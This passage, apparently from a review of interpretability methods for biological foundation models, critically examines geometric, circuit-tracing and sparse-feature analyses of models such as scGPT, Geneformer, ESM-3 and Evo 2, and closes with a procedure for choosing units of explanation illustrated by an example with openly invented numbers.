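A researcher who tests enough geometric properties will find some that seem related to biology. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) used an AI agent to propose and test 141 hypotheses about how scGPT arranges genes, and reported the failures too. About 40 gave results in the predicted direction, roughly 27 beat their main null model, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest audit.

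If 5% of worthless hypotheses pass a test, about 7 of 141 would pass by chance. Twenty-seven passed, which is well above that, but many of the hypotheses were variations on earlier successes, so they aren't independent discoveries.

The results depended heavily on the null model:

| Null model | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle each activation dimension across genes | Genes form more loops than expected in 11 of 12 layers for lung, and in all 12 for the other two datasets |
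| Rewire the links between neighbouring genes, keeping the number of links per gene | No excess of loops in any of 24 tests |
| Shuffle regulatory labels only among gene pairs with similar co-expression | The advantage of one curved distance over straight-line distance falls from 0.017 to 0.008, and is no longer significant in two of three datasets |
| Require a result to beat every null model at once | Passes in 3 of 9 groups, with support concentrated in immune tissue |

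The rewiring test may be too strict. Random rewiring breaks up the small triangles that fill in loops, so a rewired network is likely to have many persistent loops of its own. The co-expression test is more relevant to biology because it checks whether the geometry contains anything beyond the tendency of some genes to be active together. The curved distance had only a small advantage to begin with, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and about half of that advantage disappeared in this test.

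The most robust result comes from Kendiukhov, who found that groups of neighbouring genes in scGPT, combined with a database of which regulators activate or repress which genes, improved the prediction of regulatory pairs by 0.094. But the database already contains information about regulation, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from scGPT.

He also compared scGPT with Geneformer. The distances between about 320 shared genes had a correlation of 0.75 across the two models, which he takes as strong evidence that the geometry reflects biology. The geometry might instead reflect co-expression in the cells both models were trained on. One alignment method identified the matching gene in the other model 72% of the time, but 19 others did so less than 1% of the time, close to the chance level of 0.3%. The successful method starts from known gene pairs, so it may have been partly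 fitted to the matches he then tested it on.

### Curvature from the distance measure

Preprocessing can turn a straight line into a curve. Suppose a network represents developmental time *t* as the activation (1, t), with *t* running from −2 to 2. These points form a straight line. Dividing each activation by its length, as cosine similarity implicitly does, moves the points onto an arc and changes their spacing. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 are equally long on the line but cover 45 and about 18 degrees of the arc.

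The arc isn't necessarily an artefact, because many networks rescale activations before passing them to the next layer. But a researcher who reports a curve should say whether the curve also appears without the rescaling.

Geodesic distances also depend on the number of neighbours used to build the graph. Too few break the graph into pieces, while too many can create a link across the gap between two ends of a horseshoe, making distant stages seem close. Repeating the analysis with several values would show whether the result depends on this choice. Averaging can also affect what researchers find. Goodfire's vectors are averages over random parts of each genome, which cancels most information about particular genes and leaves whatever is common to the whole genome.

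### Steering along a curve

Researchers can test whether a model uses a curve by moving activations along it and checking that the output passes through the expected intermediate values. Steering along a straight line between the same two points provides the comparison. If two points lie on a circle of radius *r*, separated by an angle θ, the midpoint of the straight line is at a distance from the centre of

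r · cos(θ/2)

When two points on the circle are 120 degrees apart, the midpoint of the straight path between them is only half the radius from the centre, far from where natural activations lie. When the points are opposite, the path passes through the centre, where the activation no longer indicates any position on the circle. If the model depends on the curve, steering along the arc should give clear intermediate predictions, while steering along the straight path should give weaker or mixed ones.

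Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama between the average activations for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities changed smoothly. This supports the idea that the region affects the output. But seven days evenly spaced on a circle would be about 51 degrees apart, so the midpoint of a straight line between neighbours would be at 90% of the radius. Steering over such short steps can barely distinguish a curve from a line.

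The biological evidence is weaker. Goodfire reports no steering along the tree of life. Kendiukhov moved stem cells in his ten-dimensional map towards two cell types that are more mature, and the expected genes became more prominent both times. Moving one type of T cell towards another had no significant effect. These interventions appear to act on the extracted map, so they don't show how scGPT's own predictions would change.

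A researcher could run DNA from one bacterium through Evo 2 and shift the activations in layer 24 towards those of a distant relative. If the model uses the subspace, its predictions should move towards the second species' preferred codons, the three-letter units that specify amino acids. The researcher could then compare a straight path with a curved one through the average activations of intermediate species, and compare both with random shifts of the same length. If the straight and curved paths worked equally well, the subspace would be a sufficient explanation without the curve.

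## Circuits

A circuit describes how earlier layers of a network produce a representation and what later layers do with it, while a subspace describes only what the network represents at one layer.

### Components and features as nodes

A circuit is part of a graph whose nodes are pieces of the network and whose edges are the routes by which one piece affects a later one. In a component circuit, the nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Every component reads from the residual stream, so almost any earlier component could affect almost any later one. Finding the circuit means deciding which of these possible edges matter. For example, the methionine circuit in the smallest ESM-2 consists of one head in layer 1, one head in layer 6 and the edge between them.

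In a feature circuit, the nodes are sparse features, and an edge means that changing one feature changes another in a later layer. Feature circuits are easier to read because many nodes have biological labels, but they depend on a particular dictionary. The graph also leaves out the heads and feed-forward blocks through which one feature affects the other.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

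To test whether a circuit *C* is faithful, researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a corrupted input and measure how much of the network's performance remains:

F(C) = [L(C) − L(∅)] / [L(M) − L(∅)]

Here *L* is a score such as the average log probability of the right answer. L(M) is the score of the complete network, L(C) the score with only the circuit intact, and L(∅) the score with every component corrupted. F is 1 if the circuit preserves all the performance and 0 if it preserves none. It can exceed 1 when components outside the circuit make wrong answers more likely.

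Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced GPT-2's circuit for naming a recipient, added two further tests in 2023. A circuit is complete if it responds to damage as the network does. For every subset *K* of the circuit, this difference should be small:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A circuit is minimal if every component *v* in it matters. For each one, there should be some subset *K* of the other components that makes this difference large:

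|F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

In the earlier example of redundancy, the output was the maximum of two features, *a* and *b*. A circuit containing only *a* is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because removing *a* reduces the circuit's score to 0 while the network still scores 1 through *b*. Adding *b* makes the circuit complete. The larger circuit also passes the minimality test, since *b* matters once *a* is removed. A circuit of 20 components has about a million subsets, so researchers test only a sample of them.

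The faithfulness score also depends on which edges the evaluation leaves intact. Suppose a circuit includes one of a head's 50 outgoing edges. Edge-level evaluation keeps that edge and corrupts the other 49, but the more common source-level evaluation keeps all 50. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of circuits in language models by up to 85 percentage points.

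### How protein models detect repeats

Many proteins contain two copies of a stretch of residues, often with mutations in one copy. *Induction Meets Biology* gives the clearest account so far of a circuit in a biological model by tracing how ESM-3 and ESMC use one copy to predict masked residues in the other.

The task had three versions. The first used random sequences of 200 residues containing two identical segments, and the second used natural proteins with identical repeats. The third used natural repeats that differed at up to half of their positions, and the hidden residue was the same in both copies but next to one that differed. ESM-3 predicted the hidden residue correctly in 99.8%, 99.0% and 79.0% of cases, respectively. The researchers analysed only the correct predictions, so the circuits do not explain why the model fails on about a fifth of the approximate repeats.

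They corrupted each input by replacing every residue in the intact copy with the amino acid most often substituted for it in evolution. They used gradients to estimate how much each head and feed-forward block contributed to the right answer, then built circuits by adding components in order of importance until faithfulness passed 85%. The circuits needed about 14% of the components for identical repeats and 17% for approximate ones.

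The circuit for approximate repeats appears to work in three stages:

1. In the early layers, some heads attend to residues at fixed distances, and some neurons respond to one amino acid or to a group of similar ones. Together they represent each residue's surroundings.
2. In the middle layers, induction heads attend from the gap to the matching position in the other copy and copy the residue there. Language models contain the same kind of head.
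3. In the late layers, feed-forward blocks adjust the probabilities.

Only 7 of the 149 heads that the search consistently selected were induction heads, but they had a far larger direct effect on the prediction than any other group of heads. The input had little direct effect on them, which fits the idea that they depend on earlier layers. Some neurons that respond to repeats lowered the probability of the right answer.

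The circuit includes most of the feed-forward blocks, so listing whole blocks does little to narrow down which parts matter. Keeping only about 3% of the neurons in each block preserved almost all of the circuit's performance. Neurons are therefore a much more specific unit for this part of the mechanism, even without a sparse autoencoder.

The approximate-repeat circuit contained most of the components in the other two. It also handled identical repeats at least as well as the circuits found for them, but those circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. The researchers conclude that one core mechanism handles every type of repeat, with additions for mutated copies. Some of the difference could arise because the approximate-repeat circuit has more components. Enlarging the identical-repeat circuit to 17% and testing it on approximate repeats would help separate the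 two explanations.

The choice of corrupted input may also have hidden part of the mechanism. Swapping residues for similar ones preserves much of the chemistry, so a component that responds only to chemical similarity would behave almost the same on both inputs and receive a low score. The researchers sensibly tried other replacements too.

### Circuits built from transcoders

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing an activation, it predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. This gives a simple formula for the direct effect of feature *i* on a later feature *j* at the same position:

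effect = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, dᵢ is the direction it writes, and eⱼ is the direction that feature *j* reads. If zᵢ is 2 and the dot product of dᵢ and eⱼ is 0.5, feature *i* adds 1 to the input of feature *j*. Effects that pass between positions also depend on attention.

The dot product is the same for every input, so researchers can draw a general map of connections from the weights alone. But two features can have a large dot product even if they are never active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a correction that gives more weight to connections between features that often occur together.

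Cross-layer transcoders let each feature write to its own layer and every later one. The predicted output of the feed-forward block in layer *l* is then

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ W⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁾, summed over layers k ≤ l

where z⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the strengths of the features in layer *k* and W⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ holds the directions they write in layer *l*. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains the advantage. If a feature persists through ten layers, separate transcoders tend to learn ten versions of it, but a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once.

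In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) used cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in ESM-2, and named their method ProtoMech. The conference abstract reports that ProtoMech recovers 82% to 89% of ESM-2's performance. According to a summary on the website Papernotes, circuits containing less than 1% of the features still recover 79%. *AI as Biology's Digital Microscope*, an introduction by the developers, describes a feature that detects HRD, a conserved three-residue motif at the catalytic site of many kinases.

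*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) also traces circuits of ordinary sparse features in ESMFold, which predicts protein structures from ESM-2's activations. ESMFold keeps one set of activations for single residues and another for pairs. In these circuits, the effects of residue features on pair features account for a larger share of the incoming influence than effects in the other direction.

A transcoder circuit describes a substitute for the network, so its value depends on how closely the substitute matches the original. For a single input, researchers usually copy the attention weights from the original network and add back whatever the transcoder failed to predict. The substitute matches the original exactly only because of these corrections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when cross-layer transcoders fully replaced a language model's activations, the top prediction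 stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts. ProtoMech's figures are not directly comparable, because a protein classifier can often tolerate errors that would change a language model's top prediction.

### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

Critics argue that letting features write to later layers encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. Suppose layer 1 of a protein model detects the HRD motif. Layer 2 reads this result and adds the information "kinase", which layer 3 uses. Separate transcoders for each layer would need one active feature for the motif and another for "kinase". A cross-layer transcoder can use a single layer-1 feature that writes both. This makes the same predictions with fewer active features, so training favours it, but the resulting graph omits the step in layer 2.

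The two circuits differ under intervention. If a researcher removes the motif signal from the residual stream just before layer 2, the real network stops adding "kinase". The transcoder has already computed its feature in layer 1, so it predicts that "kinase" will still appear.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that fits this concern. Its cross-layer transcoder distributed 360 active features per token across the 36 layers of a language model. Layer 16 received about 14 and the last layer fewer than one, partly because features from earlier layers can reconstruct the outputs of the last ones. This uneven distribution could reflect shortcuts, or it could mean that the last layers mostly strengthen information that is already there, in which case merging the steps is correct.

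*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* points out that the design is meant to merge repeated features, so defenders can reply that a shorter graph isn't necessarily less faithful. Another reply is to improve the transcoder. Zhuo and colleagues' version left 27% of the variance in feed-forward outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the usual design, and more of each graph ran through features instead of error corrections. But a transcoder full of shortcuts could score well on both measures, because they don't test whether the intermediate steps are right. Neither reply removes the need to intervene between layers in the original network.

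### A transcoder circuit in a single-cell model

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) trained transcoders on C2S, a language model that reads a cell as a written list of gene names. Replacing every feed-forward block with its transcoder raised the prediction error from 2.48 to 4.63, and removing the blocks raised it to 12.67. The transcoders therefore recovered about 79% of the reduction in error that the blocks provide. Even so, if the error uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability of the correct next token was on average between eight and nine times lower than in the original model.

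C2S splits gene names into fragments, which makes its features harder to interpret. For instance, one feature responded to "OL" in GOLGA4 and GOLPH3. Hosokawa and colleagues judged that 7 of 20 randomly chosen features corresponded to particular genes or gene families.

They then traced how C2S recognised one endothelial cell, the type that lines blood vessels. The circuit included features for VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, genes closely associated with these cells. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because many of the circuit's other features responded to words in the prompt or had no clear biological meaning. VWF, a standard marker of endothelial cells, was also second in the list of genes, so a much simpler method could have picked it out.

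### Tracing features through Geneformer and scGPT

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, mapped connections between sparse features on a much larger scale:

1. Run the model on a cell and record the strength of every feature in every layer.
2. Set one source feature to zero and run the remaining layers again.
3. Record the change Δ in each later feature.
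4. Repeat for 200 cells and calculate d = mean(Δ) / standard deviation(Δ). Draw an edge if |d| exceeds 0.5 and Δ has the same sign in more than 70% of cells.

He traced 30 features from each chosen layer, selecting those with the most significant database labels. Four experiments, three on Geneformer and one on scGPT, gave a combined 96,892 edges, which is not a count of distinct connections in one network. The preprint's figures also conflict. It reports 52,116 edges for the main Geneformer experiment, but its counts by source layer add up to 164,872.

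Kendiukhov calls 65% to 89% of the edges "inhibitory", depending on the experiment, meaning that removing the source weakens the target. This is the opposite of the term's meaning in neuroscience, because the source normally supports the target.

About 53% of the edges between labelled features were biologically coherent in the main Geneformer experiment and in scGPT, meaning that the two features shared at least one database term. Kendiukhov says this is far above chance but doesn't calculate a chance level. The chance level could be high, because the source features had unusually many terms. If one feature has 100 terms and another has 20, all drawn at random from 3,000, there is a 49% chance that they share at least one. Some of the reported pairs shared more than 140 terms, so 53% may not be far above chance. Comparing each target with other features in its layer that have as many terms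 would settle this.

Kendiukhov measured each feature's effects only in later layers, so every edge he found had to run from an earlier layer to a later one. The direction of the 300 edges from DNA-repair features to cell-cycle features therefore can't confirm that Geneformer's layers follow the order of events in a cell, though he takes it as confirmation. Counting edges from cell-cycle features to DNA-repair features would be more informative.

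The agreement between models is better evidence of shared structure. Geneformer and scGPT had 1,142 pairs of linked labels in common, 10.6 times as many as with shuffled labels. But both models may have learned these links from the same co-expression patterns.

Kendiukhov also converted the edges into predictions about genes and compared them with a CRISPRi screen. The predictions had the right direction of change 56.4% of the time, and the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.038. He treats 50% as the chance level, but that holds only if increases and decreases are equally common in the predictions or in the measured changes. If 80% of predictions and 60% of measured changes were decreases, for example, unrelated predictions would agree 56% of the time. For 36 of the 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included more responsive genes than expected at the 5% level,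 but about 30 would pass that test by chance. These results give almost no reason to use the circuit as a map of gene regulation.

### The exhaustive map

In a follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5 of Geneformer and found 1,393,850 edges. He describes this as a 27-fold expansion over the 52,116 edges from his earlier, selective sample. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the earlier edges came from 120 features in four layers (the follow-up incorrectly gives 30 features in layer 5), and he measured their effects in more layers and with ten times as many cells.

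A feature in layer 5 had about 171 edges to layer 6 and 63 to layer 17 in the exhaustive map, compared with 191 and 62 in the selective one. The exhaustive map's larger total therefore comes mainly from tracing more features. With only 20 cells, the threshold for *d* is lenient. If each cell gives one independent measurement, random changes would pass it about 4% of the time before the rule about consistent signs is applied, and the edges are only 2.5% of all the pairs tested. The similar density in the 200-cell experiment suggests that many edges are real, but removing random directions of the same length would show how many edges to expect from any disturbance.

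Kendiukhov warns that choosing features by their labels misses important ones, because 8 of the 20 most connected features had no label. The warning is sensible, but the most connected features were not especially likely to be missed, since 46% of all features, or about 9 in every 20, had no label.

The follow-up's main claim is that Geneformer is highly redundant. He removed features from the same pathway separately and together, and calculated

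R = |d(A, B and C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

The average ratio was 0.59 for three features and 0.74 for two, where he expected 1 if the effects added up. But *d* divides the average change by its standard deviation, so *d* doesn't add up even when the effects do. Suppose three features have equal effects that vary independently between cells. Removing all three triples the average change but also multiplies the standard deviation by √3, so the ratio is √3/3, or 0.58. For two features, it is 0.71.

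These values are close to 0.59 and 0.74, even though the example has no redundancy. In several groups, removing the third feature had almost no additional effect. This fits redundancy better, but that feature might also have had little effect alone. Geneformer may well be redundant, but showing it would require the same calculation with the average changes themselves.

### Are features the natural unit?

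Kendiukhov argues from his circuit tracing that features, not components, are "the natural unit of biological computation in these models". His argument has four premises, the last of which he doesn't state:

1. Removing attention heads and feed-forward blocks had no effect on Geneformer's behaviour.
2. Removing single features changes hundreds or thousands of later features.
3. More than half of the connections between labelled features link related biology.
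4. The natural unit of a model is the one whose removal has widespread, biologically coherent effects.

The first premise rests on his ablations in Geneformer, where the score probably came from a layer that many of the removed components couldn't affect. For features, he measured a different outcome, which was the change in other features. Removing an attention head would very likely change later features too, so the contrast between heads and features may come from the choice of outcome.

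The widespread effects of removing a feature don't show that features are the right unit either, since removing an arbitrary direction could also disturb thousands of later features. Every effect of one feature on a later one passes through heads and feed-forward blocks, so a circuit of features and a circuit of heads and blocks can describe the same computation.

His own results raise a further problem for the premise about coherence. He traced circuits in the same Geneformer with the same 200 K562 cells, first using autoencoders trained only on K562 cells, then using those trained on the mixture of K562 cells and healthy tissues. Coherence rose from 52.9% to 68.8%, although the network's computation was identical. When he kept the mixed autoencoders and changed the input cells, coherence was almost the same, at 68.5%. He concludes that coherence depends on the autoencoder, not the cells.

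If coherence depends on the dictionary, a high value can't by itself show that features are the natural unit of Geneformer. Kendiukhov suggests that diverse data give cleaner features, so he could reply that the mixed dictionary comes closer to the natural ones. But that reply assumes natural features exist, and it uses coherence to judge both the dictionary and the model. The dictionaries also differed in more than their training data. The mixed autoencoders covered only four layers, and each dictionary had its own source features, so some of the gain in coherence could come from those layers or from features with more database terms.

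A direct test would remove heads, features and random directions, scale the removals so that each changes the activations by the same amount, and compare their effects on Geneformer's gene predictions. Even if features did best, that advantage would have to hold with new dictionaries before it seemed right to call them "natural".

### Many circuits for one mechanism

Searching the same trained network for a circuit can give different results. Makou and colleagues review evidence that the result depends on the inputs, the way researchers corrupt them, and the threshold for keeping an edge. They also cite an exhaustive search of toy networks in which several distinct circuits passed the usual tests at once.

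Their own experiment used a task much like the protein one. Given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, a Pythia language model must predict D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. To find circuits, they ran ACDC, a method that repeatedly removes the edges with the least effect, three times per condition in each of five models. This gave 75 circuits.

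Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits for rare and common tokens implement the same computation, even though their edges differ and the circuits for rare tokens are larger. Edges found in only one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and exchanging internal activations between bands also worked. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

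Redundancy can explain this. If two edges do the same job, the search can remove either one, and the other then becomes essential. Small differences in the inputs can determine which one the search removes. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so a single search can't identify *the* circuit for a behaviour. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that most searches select, much as *Induction Meets Biology* did with attention heads.

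Their tests could have missed real specialisation, so they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The finding about Pythia is therefore fairly convincing for connections between components. They did not test the features inside a component, which could still be specialised.

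All the circuits for a given Pythia model came from one trained copy, so the study doesn't show what would survive retraining. The repeat-detection study provides a hint because it covers two separately trained models, ESM-3 and ESMC. They have different numbers of heads, so a list of head numbers from one can't be applied to the other. Yet both use heads that track fixed distances, followed by induction heads that copy the matching residue. Only ESM-3 had important neurons for groups of amino acids that disrupt helices, perhaps because its training included protein structures.

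Two models from the same line of research are a small sample, and the five copies of ESM-1v would allow a better test. A researcher could trace the repeat circuit several times in each copy to separate differences caused by the search from differences caused by training. If all five copies relied on induction heads, but in different layers and with different connections, the mechanism would be the stable unit of explanation, and each list of edges would describe only one copy.

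## Choosing a unit for a given task

Researchers have described the repeat circuit in ESM-3 in terms of feed-forward blocks, attention heads and neurons, which allows a rare direct comparison of these units on one task. *Induction Meets Biology* reports five searches. Of the 47 blocks found at least once, 45 (96%) appeared in four or more circuits, compared with 83% of the heads and 36% of the neurons.

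Heads are the most reproducible unit once we allow for chance. Blocks score higher on stability, but ESM-3 has only 48 of them and the circuits contained most of them. Random circuits of the same size would score between 65% and 98%, depending on exactly how many blocks each one had, while randomly selected heads or neurons would score below 1%. Neurons are less reproducible than heads but narrow the explanation down further, because the circuit needs only a small share of them. All five searches used one trained copy of ESM-3, so the ranking might change after retraining.

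### Sparse features and whole activations

Most other comparisons are between sparse features and the activations they come from. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, features from Evo 2 matched annotations of human DNA better than its raw activations did in 42 of 55 tests. In 26 of those tests, the features reached an F1 above 0.7. This is a reason to start with sparse features when looking for one readable part of the model that matches a known type of sequence. However, the features had an advantage if, as usual, they outnumbered the values in an activation. The matches also improved when the autoencoder's training data included more species and longer stretches of DNA, so a poor match may be due to the training data rather than to what Evo 2 represents. A good match does not show whether Evo 2 uses the feature.

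A classifier that reads the whole activation is a stronger baseline for a sparse feature than any single number in that activation. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) compared a feature with such a classifier on detecting prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. Earlier work on Evo 2 had identified the feature, number 19746, as active in prophages. Lindsey and colleagues used it to search 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 known prophages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feature scored 0.636 on average and a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. The best conventional tool, geNomad, scored 0.794.

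That is impressive for a single feature, since the classifier had the whole activation and labelled examples to learn from. The gap is also small compared with the gain from smoothing and filtering the classifier's output, which raised its score from 0.439 to 0.680. But the feature's score is an average, and its performance varied widely between genomes. In some it was active almost only in prophages, while in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places.

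Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the feature may fail on some genomes because Evo 2 learned too little about some groups of bacteria, or because it spreads the prophage signal over several features. Comparing the feature's scores with the classifier's, genome by genome, would help separate these explanations. If Evo 2 lacks the information, the classifier should fail on the same genomes as the feature. If the classifier succeeds where the feature fails, Evo 2 has the information but one feature doesn't capture it. For now, someone annotating new genomes should prefer geNomad, and someone asking what Evo 2 has learned about viruses could start with the feature.

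Using all the features together can preserve nearly everything in the activation. Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026), in *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, fine-tuned the smallest ESM-2 to predict the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibody fragments) unfold. On 147 test sequences, predictions from sparse features had a rank correlation of 0.787 with the measured temperatures, compared with 0.780 for the original activations. The two are effectively tied, since the 95% confidence interval for the activations was 0.689 to 0.849.

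Features would still be the better unit if each one had a clear meaning. The feature with the largest positive weight was active at a glutamate in position 51, one of four positions that help nanobodies stay stable on their own. But several of the 20 features with the largest weights were hard to interpret. Murakami and colleagues also checked nine mutations with physics simulations. The simulations agreed with the feature-based predictions on the direction of the stability change for eight of them, but agreed less well on its size. For one nanobody, the simulation favoured a mutation at position 41, which a feature had picked out, while the feature-based model predicted a larger gain at position 42.

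A feature that is active only at a glutamate in position 51 adds little to knowing that the sequence has a glutamate there. A linear model that receives only the residue at each position would be a useful baseline for the features. If it predicted unfolding temperatures equally well, residues would be the better unit for an engineer, who has to choose residues anyway.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) tested whether features help when laboratory data are scarce. They trained linear models on the sparse features, activations or output scores of a larger ESM-2, using between 8 and 384 measured variants of a protein. Features beat the alternatives in 58% of tests. With 24 randomly chosen variants, the average correlation with measured function across six datasets was 0.42 for features and 0.39 for activations. With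 384 variants, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.66. The choice of unit therefore made little difference to prediction, and almost none with 384 variants.

The difference was larger for design. Raising the most predictive features produced the best variant in five of the six datasets. However, the activation-based designs came from a different search method, which could account for some of the gain. A neural network also scored the designs for every dataset except one, which had laboratory measurements for every combination of mutations at four positions. On that dataset, the best feature-based design scored 3.89, the best random design 3.61 and the best activation-based design 1.69. A design study that compared features only with ESM-2's activations, and not with random mutation, could therefore make features look far more useful than they are.

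### Units from outside the model

For some tasks, the best units are measurements of the data rather than parts of the neural network. DNA sequencing software often reports large insertions and deletions that don't exist. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* (Kalra, Paulin and Sedlazeck, 2026) compared ways to remove these false reports. A random forest using 15 named measurements, such as the number of DNA reads that support a variant, reached an F1 of 95.7%. Filters based on Evo 2's sparse features reached 91.1% to 92.4%, below the 93.8% that accepting every report would have scored.

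This is a harsh test of sparse features, because Evo 2 receives only the DNA sequence and many false reports come from the sequencing process. Raw activations would have had the same disadvantage, so a researcher who compared only features and activations might never have noticed that both were poor choices.

One feature was still useful as a description. Of the deletions that activated it, 98.7% overlapped an Alu element, a sequence of about 300 letters that occurs throughout the human genome. To test how specific the feature is, one could compare these deletions with others of the same length, many of which are probably Alu elements too.

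### Comparisons across seeds

Few studies have retrained a biological model and compared how consistent different units of explanation are across the retrained copies. Explanations of the five copies of Basenji2 were more consistent for whole motifs than for single letters, while explanations of the networks that Claborne and colleagues trained were inconsistent for both molecules and biological processes. Apparently no such comparison covers attention heads or sparse features. The remaining evidence covers one unit at a time, and some of the tests are easy to pass. Schuster trained an autoencoder on a single-cell model with different seeds and found similar numbers of active features and of features specific to one cell type, but two dictionaries could match on both counts without having any features in common.

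*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) took a model that designs drug molecules and matched its individual features between runs. The average best match had a cosine similarity of 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. About 1% of features exceeded 0.7, and no random pair did. The paper recommends making claims only about these reproducible features. If each run also retrained the underlying model, the test was too strict, because directions in separately trained networks aren't comparable.

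A coarser unit, a single score per cell, has been much more consistent across seeds in a single-cell model. *LeCellModel* (2026) scores how common or rare each cell's pattern of gene expression is. Across four seeds, the rankings of the same cells had an average correlation of 0.965 for one group of immune cells and 0.843 for another. About 90% of the rarest 1% of cells in one run were also in the rarest 1% of another, compared with 1% by chance. But one score per cell explains much less than a dictionary of features, and a simple property, such as how many genes a cell expresses, might also give a stable ranking.

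### A procedure for choosing

These comparisons and the five criteria for a good unit suggest the following procedure:

1. State the question, including the contrast, and say who will use the answer.
2. Name the intervention that would matter to that person, such as mutating a letter, silencing a gene or switching off part of the model.
3. List two or three candidate units. Always include the simplest, even if it comes from outside the model.
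4. Fix the baselines, controls, scoring methods and thresholds before looking at the results.
5. Measure each candidate's faithfulness, its gain over the baseline and its chance-corrected stability.
6. Intervene on the candidates, using at least one test on which they disagree.
7. If the claim is about biology, test it against evidence that doesn't come from the model.
8. Report the finest unit that passes, or report that none does.

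Step 4 includes scoring methods because the choice of method can determine which genes are reported. *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* ranked genes in one network by attention weights, by SHAP and by how much accuracy fell when a gene's values were shuffled. The three top-20 lists had no gene in common. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a similar problem with training settings, which can change the reported genes without changing accuracy. A researcher who tries several methods and reports the most plausible list is partly choosing the explanation.

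A good control keeps everything about the data except the relationship under study. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* created decoy genetic variants by reassigning people's genotypes to other people. The decoys were as common as the real variants and kept the correlations between neighbouring variants, but had no connection to the trait. An attribution method that ranks decoys highly is therefore unreliable. For sparse features, an untrained dictionary can serve as the control. Lu and colleagues used a fixed rule to assign known protein annotations to features from RumiFold. The rule labelled 13.7% of the features, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary.

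Most researchers cannot realistically retrain Evo 2 ten times for step 5, so they may have to retrain only the autoencoder and limit their claim to the published copy of Evo 2.

Step 7 is still necessary after a successful stability test. P-NET's importance scores, for example, were reproducible even when the labels were meaningless. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* similarly treats genes that recur across data splits as reproducible interpretations of a model, and reports outside support for them separately.

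Like proportionality, the word "finest" in step 8 applies only when one candidate is a more detailed description of another. If a motif and a sparse feature both pass, the choice should depend on the intervention named in step 2. A laboratory that can edit DNA needs the motif, while someone trying to change the model's behaviour may need the feature.

### A worked example with invented numbers

*DeepVRegulome* (2025) describes a change from G to C near the gene *GATAD2B* that disrupts a binding site for the transcription factor ETS1 and lowers a DNA language model's attention to the site. The drop in attention suggests an explanation for the model's prediction but doesn't test it. The example below follows a similar variant through the whole procedure, and all its numbers are invented.

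A network takes the 200 letters of a promoter, the stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, and predicts the promoter's activity. Changing one letter lowers the predicted activity by 1.20 on a log₂ scale, or about 56%. The network's developers label any fall above 1 "harmful". The question is why the network predicts such a large fall for this change but not for most other single-letter changes. A laboratory will use the answer to design a reporter assay, so the relevant intervention is editing a short stretch of DNA.

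The team chooses three candidates: letter scores from DeepLIFT, the ETS1 motif that the variant disrupts, and a sparse feature labelled "ETS1 site". The baseline predicts the effect of a variant from its distance to the start of the gene. Before running anything, the team sets three thresholds:

- The candidate must predict the network's response to 300 other variants, with a correlation at least 0.20 above the baseline.
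- Its chance-corrected stability must be at least 0.50.
- Intervening on it must reproduce at least half of the fall of 1.20.

The team then retrains the network ten times from new seeds. All ten copies also classify the variant as harmful, so there is a shared prediction to explain. For each copy, the team recalculates the letter scores, extracts motifs again and trains a new autoencoder.

| Measure | Letter scores | Motif | Sparse feature |
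|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the network's response to 300 other variants (baseline 0.30) | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Average reappearance in ten retrainings | 43% | 90% | 40% |
| Reappearance expected by chance | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance-corrected stability | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.37 |

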